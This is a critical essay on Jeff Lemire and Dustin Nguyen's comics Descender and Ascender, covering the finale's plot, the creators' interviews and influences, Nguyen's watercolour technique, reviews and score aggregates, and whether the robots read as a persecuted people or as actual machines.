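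The fourth volume, *Star Seed*, begins with his account of the missing years. The Descenders' machines took him to a world of data, where he learned of a world of magic. They forbade him to look for it, but he went anyway and took a Descender with him. Both worlds gave him gifts. You Don't Read Comics' *Ascender #15* reports that the inhabitants call the two worlds the "twin hearts of the universe". Nguyen paints the beings of both worlds as the same featureless figures, red for the machines and blue for magic.

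If the universe has two hearts, the Descenders' claim that all life came from them seems at most half true. They had judged organics for despising another kind of being, yet they refused to let TIM-21 go to meet one.

Everyone then gathers on Dirishu. In issue 17, TIM-21 fights a magical duel and loses badly. The Fandom Post's *Ascender #17 Review* (2021) names Mother as his opponent, but Comic Watch's *Ascender #17* names her sister, and the following issue confirms this. Comic Watch quotes the sister saying she had almost forgotten how much fun it is to destroy robots. Elsewhere on the moon, the Gnishians and their scrappers chase Mila's group into a dead end. Mizerd hides the group with a spell, but one of the pursuers sees through it, and Mizerd falls. Mila picks up his staff and, according to Holly-Rosing, blasts the attackers into a slag heap.

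TIM-21 has saved a machine to use against Mother's sister. In issue 18, Mother kills her sister in the confusion and takes back her power. Driller saves TIM-21. Mother now wants the magic that TIM-21 carries, but You Don't Read Comics' *Ascender #18* explains that it is meant for "one between", someone both machine and flesh, and that only such a person can defeat her.

This is most likely Effie, the former Queen Between. Comic Watch's *Ascender #18* says that Mila saves the day, but also that Effie's terrible life prepared her to help save Mila, which suggests that mother and daughter save the day together. Quon redeems himself, and Bandit lives. Kanto gives his body to TIM-21, so Andy's brother is a grown man when they reunite. One reader on Comic Book Roundup's *Ascender #18* complained that Mila, who had thought both her parents were dead, hugs only Effie.

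Machines come back in the sense that TIM-21, Driller and Bandit are home and Mother is no longer there to ban them. The ending favours a balance between machine and magic. In dialogue a reader quotes on the Goodreads page for *Ascender, Vol. 4*, Telsa tells TIM-21 it is too late for balance, and he answers that it is never too late. That doesn't mean the robots the Descenders took away will return to live among organics. Reviewers of the finale focus on the family's reunion and the defeat of the witches.

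*Ascender* settles the old conflict for one family and mostly drops it for everyone else. In *Descender*, the conflict was over how organics treat the robots who work for them. *Ascender* replaces it with a contest between technology and magic, which a person who combines flesh and machine can win. Effie is a good choice for that role, since organics and robots both used to despise cyborgs. But her victory over Mother doesn't settle what a mining company owes its drilling robot. The Gnishians were still hunting on Dirishu one issue earlier, and for ten years the other survivors have had almost no robots to treat well or badly.

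## What the makers intended and how critics read it

*Ascender* may have moved on from the treatment of robots because machines were never Lemire's main interest. At the San Diego comics convention in July 2015, four months into *Descender*, he told Reactor that he was "not so much interested in telling stories about machines as people". He used robots as a metaphor for outsiders of any kind, and to write about race in particular. He also said he just wanted to tell a cool science fiction story about a robot.

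### The books and films behind it

In Paste's *It's going to be a very emotional story*, published the week of the first issue, Lemire said he couldn't remember what had first given him the idea. Some months later, in Barnes & Noble's *And a (Robot) Child Shall Lead Them*, he traced it to a mental picture of a robot boy on the run through space.

In 2014 Lemire came to love *Pluto*, Naoki Urasawa's manga retelling of the Astro Boy story, and tracked down Jack Kirby's 1970s comics spun off from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which feature a robot called Machine Man. Stanley Kubrick's *2001* was his favourite film. In PopMatters' *Jeff Lemire on the Coming-Through-Slaughter of ‘Descender’*, he credits Kubrick for the slow, near-silent pages where TIM-21 wanders through the dead colony. He learned from Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion* how thoroughly he would have to work out his planets. He was embarrassed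 that he had never read Isaac Asimov, the best-known writer of robot stories.

Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, another story about a robot boy who loves a human family, influenced Lemire even though he hadn't liked it much. He said in Den of Geek's *Jeff Lemire Interview* that he had kept imagining how he would do similar things differently. In Monje's *Interview with Jeff Lemire talking about Descender*, he said TIM-21 also reminded him of Lester, the lonely orphan in his earlier work *Essex County*. Monje suggests four other influences in that interview, and Lemire accepts "the three you named".

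Kirby also inspired the Harvesters. Lemire sent Nguyen pictures of Kirby's Celestials, giant space gods, and Nguyen added the stillness of the Easter Island statues. In SKTCHD's *Dustin Nguyen Explores the Galaxy in “Descender” #1* (2015), Nguyen explains that he wanted the Harvesters to look very old and unlike anything humans could have built. He said this almost three years before issues 27 and 28 revealed the Harvesters' origins, so the makers probably had at least a rough idea of those origins from the start.

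### What Lemire said it was about

Lemire connected the hatred of robots with the years after 9/11 in two interviews around the launch. He told PopMatters that he had started making comics shortly before the attacks and developed his voice as a storyteller while watching what followed. Paste's interviewer brought up Islam first, comparing the robot culls to the way people blame a whole religion for its extremists. Lemire agreed that current politics "absolutely" informed the book, and said that fear, ignorance and paranoia had shaped how Americans and Canadians viewed Islam. The PopMatters interview is the stronger evidence because Lemire raised the attacks there without being prompted.

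Lemire also kept returning to technology. Seeing his six-year-old son with an iPhone made him think of his own childhood without a home computer. He told Paste that one of the comic's running questions was whether to fear or embrace that kind of change. In a June 2015 interview with Lu for The Beat, he called robots "the ultimate symbol of human arrogance" because people make them in their own image and then, in this story, destroy them for outgrowing their makers. He also called Canada's treatment of its Indigenous peoples cultural genocide in that interview, but he was talking about another book, *Roughneck*.

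In August, in ComicsAlliance's *I Just Love the World-Building*, Lemire said that he never starts from themes or from what a character represents. He starts with characters and an emotion, and usually notices the themes when he looks back. This is consistent with the earlier interviews, because he had outlined the whole series before the first issue came out and already had plenty to look back on. But it makes his remarks about 9/11 and race closer to an interpretation after the fact than to a plan.

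Lemire's interpretation also changed. He told Lu that *Sweet Tooth* and *Descender* were about his fears for his son. When the Chicago Review of Books asked in April 2017 whether he drew on being a father, he answered, "Not really anything specific, no", and said he had written *Sweet Tooth* before he had a child.

Most of these statements date from 2015, when Lemire was planning about 24 issues. By April 2017 he had an outline for 36, and he ended the comic at 32. Some of what he said early on doesn't fit the finished comic well. He told PopMatters that he was trying to make the robots much more human than everyone else, which suits TIM-21 but not the genocidal Hardwire. He promised Paste some sadness and "a lot of hope", but in the ending, three years later, almost everybody on the core worlds dies. Nguyen also shaped the story, and the robot afterlife grew out of an idea he had after reading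 the pitch.

The interviews are therefore good evidence of what Lemire had in mind when he began, but weaker evidence of what the comic means. If he thinks the culls resemble the treatment of Muslims, readers have a reason to look for the resemblance, but they still have to find it in the comic itself.

Lemire's illustrated memoir, *10,000 Ink Stains*, came out in July 2025. Kirkus Reviews says each chapter mostly covers the origin of one book, and Penguin Random House lists *Descender* among them. The memoir is the obvious place to look for a fuller account of the comic's origin, though ten years earlier Lemire had already forgotten where the idea came from.

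### Why Nguyen painted it

Nguyen's reasons for choosing watercolour were mostly practical. He told SKTCHD that he hates computers and can never tell when a digital page is finished, whereas with a painting, "good or bad, I'm freaking done". In autumn 2015, he told AIPT's *RoboTalk* that he also wanted to enjoy the daily work and get better at the medium. About a year later, he told Threadless that he had grown up on painted comics by Jon Muth and Kent Williams. By then he had also found that doing all the art himself helped him control his schedule.

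Nguyen had roughly six weeks for each issue. He began with loose pencil shapes on heavy watercolour paper to make sure the story flowed, then tightened the drawing, painted it, and added lines on top in ink or coloured pencil. He then scanned the pages and cleaned off the dust. He painted the borders between panels by hand too, partly to use up leftover paint and partly because he loved the handmade look of the books Lemire draws himself. He told Reactor that he would probably have worked digitally with any other writer.

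Lemire thought Nguyen's painting embodied the comic's theme because it put a tension between the mechanical and the organic into every panel. But he told Paste that he didn't think they had planned it. Nguyen had asked to paint their next project before either of them knew it would be *Descender*.

Nguyen used to do 3D design for an engineering firm, and Lemire says his robots could be taken apart and put back together if somebody built them. But Nguyen draws them with the same soft edges and washes of colour as the people. The resemblance is a happy accident, but it can still affect how people read the comic. Kotaku Australia's reviewer at first thought TIM-21 was human. He is supposed to look like a boy, but a harder, shinier style might have made it clear that he was a robot.

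Nguyen switched to a smoother paper for *Ascender*, possibly because it was fantasy. He told Higuera, who interviewed him about *The Art of Descender*, that he couldn't remember why.

### Praise and complaints

Kotaku Australia's reviewer, writing after three issues, called the culls an ethnic cleansing. The reviewer argued that, as in many real conflicts, an outsider attacks a mixed society whose members then turn on one another, and that crowds treat the massacre of robots as a public spectacle. The reviewer also thought organics and robots had got along before the attack, which seems too generous given later issues, where Driller's boss is working Scoops to pieces well before the Harvesters come. The Stylus's reviewer, reviewing the whole series, called it an allegory for genocide and for the effects of white supremacy and slavery, a reading that better accounts for how robots were treated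 before the attack. Irwin didn't tie the comic to any particular history, and saw prejudice, hatred and war feeding one another in a loop that only empathy could break.

Nearly everyone praises Nguyen's art, including people who have doubts about the story. Snyder, who reviewed the series for Comic Bastards, gave issue 27 a 6 out of 10 because much of its information felt unnecessary, but he called the art its real star. He gave issue 31 three out of five, writing that the series had begun as something quiet and "almost meditative" about AI, but now all the characters seemed to be screaming at each other. He also found Mizerd's teleportation spell out of place. That is a little harsh, since Lemire had already introduced Mizerd as a wizard, though the comic could have established sooner that he can teleport.

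Reviewers were warmer about the finale. ComicBook.com's Chase Magnett thought it delivered what Lemire had been foreshadowing for a year. Mickey Durkin of Sequential Planet enjoyed it despite finding that it left more questions than answers.

*Ascender* divided critics more sharply. Quaintance gave the first issue 8.5 out of 10 in *Ascender #1 is a fascinating realignment of the world from Descender* and thought the move to fantasy had given Lemire and Nguyen a new sense of freedom. The Comics Journal's critic found a "bankruptcy of ideas" in the same issue, counted at least six *Star Wars* references, and praised only Nguyen's painting and cartooning. The charge of borrowing has some merit, and Lemire's list of influences suggests that it could apply to *Descender* too. But the critic also couldn't recall ever finishing a Lemire series, which makes their judgment of a sequel less reliable.

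One AIPT review ranks *Ascender* above most of *Descender*, but AIPT's June 2020 review of the second volume is disappointed. That reviewer considers world-building Lemire's weak point (Lemire has said it's what he loves most about science fiction) and thought that filling in the missing ten years had used up the first volume's sense of wonder. The reviewer also disliked the scene in which Effie, now feral, begs Andy to kill her and he does, and called it "fridging", or killing a woman so that a man can be sad. Effie is back by the last issue, but the scene still uses her this way.

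### What the scores are worth

Comic Book Roundup, which averages reviewers' scores, gives *Descender* 8.2 out of 10 from 227 critics' reviews and 8.5 from 776 users' reviews. The averages for the six volumes range from 7.5 for the third to 8.6 for the first two. The site's *Ascender Compendium* gives *Ascender* 8.8 from 106 critics' reviews. Its user score of 9.8 comes from two reviews, which are too few to be meaningful.

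Most issues had few reviews, despite the large totals. Comic Book Roundup's list for the first volume shows 42 reviews for issue 1 and only eight for issue 6. The first six issues account for 102 of the 227 reviews, while the last six had between four and eight each. With so few reviews, one critic can move an issue's average by half a point. Without Snyder's 6.0, issue 27 would have averaged about 8.5 instead of 8.0.

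Three outlets scored both issue 27 and the finale, and none scored the finale higher. Black Nerd Problems went from 9.8 to 9.5, while The Fandom Post stayed at 9.0 and ComicBook.com at 8.0. The finale's average was still much higher, at 9.0, because the two harshest outlets dropped out and three more generous ones joined. *Ascender*'s lead over *Descender* may have a similar cause, since critics who disliked the first series could have stopped reading during its 32 issues. The scores are therefore a poor way to rank the volumes, though they are decent evidence that the critics who kept reviewing were happy.

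### Persecuted people or actual machines

Paste opened its 2015 interview with Lemire by citing warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. When the interviewer asked whether any of this had been on his mind, Lemire said "A little bit" and went on to talk about his son. He was more definite with PopMatters, saying the book grew out of fear of the singularity, the point at which machines surpass people. By July he was describing the singularity as imminent.

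Ten years later, on 22 November 2025, Modern Minorities' *MMreads* (2025) returned to the subject in a 67-minute podcast conversation about both series. Its description opens with a call for "some sort of framework to say what is okay and what is not okay", which people would revisit as the technology changes. It also lists "unfinished reparations" among what remains after a robot apocalypse, presumably meaning a debt to the robots. It ends with the claim, apparently a joke, that the speakers have solved the current AI problem.

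No researcher or company working on AI appears to have used *Descender*. There is also little scholarship on the comic, and the one substantial study seems to be Admirand's article on sacrificial love, published in the journal *Humanities* in April 2025. Admirand argues that cases involving robots can mirror ethical struggles between humans.

That is also roughly how Lemire uses them, and it works well for the culls, in which frightened people blame a whole group for an attack by strangers and kill whoever is nearest. It works less well for the codex, because TIM-21 really does share code with the machines that killed billions. Ordinary Muslims shared a religion with the 9/11 hijackers, and treating that as a sign of danger was the prejudice Lemire had in mind. But it often makes sense to judge one machine by another. If a lift falls because of a software fault, the owners of other lifts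 with the same software should stop using them. The UGC's interest in TIM-21's codex is therefore sensible engineering if he is a machine, but something like racial profiling if he stands for a minority.

The two readings also conflict over whether it is fair to doubt that robots have feelings. In the allegory, the robots stand for a persecuted people, so the doubt is an insult and Telsa's early contempt for TIM-21 is plain bigotry. It is reasonable to ask whether an actual machine has feelings, and the answer affects what people owe it. Readers who apply the allegory directly to real AI are assuming that it does have feelings.

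The podcast's framework has the same problem. Rules about which minds a company may build and who may switch them off are ordinary safety regulation when applied to machines but would be monstrous if applied to an ethnic group.

The reading of the comic as an allegory of persecution has more support, both in Lemire's interviews and in the comic itself, where most of the people destroying robots never ask which ones are dangerous. But the allegory doesn't fit Quon well. He copied a technology without knowing what it was for, gave it a child's face and sold it to families, and his relation to the victims has no close parallel in the history of persecution.
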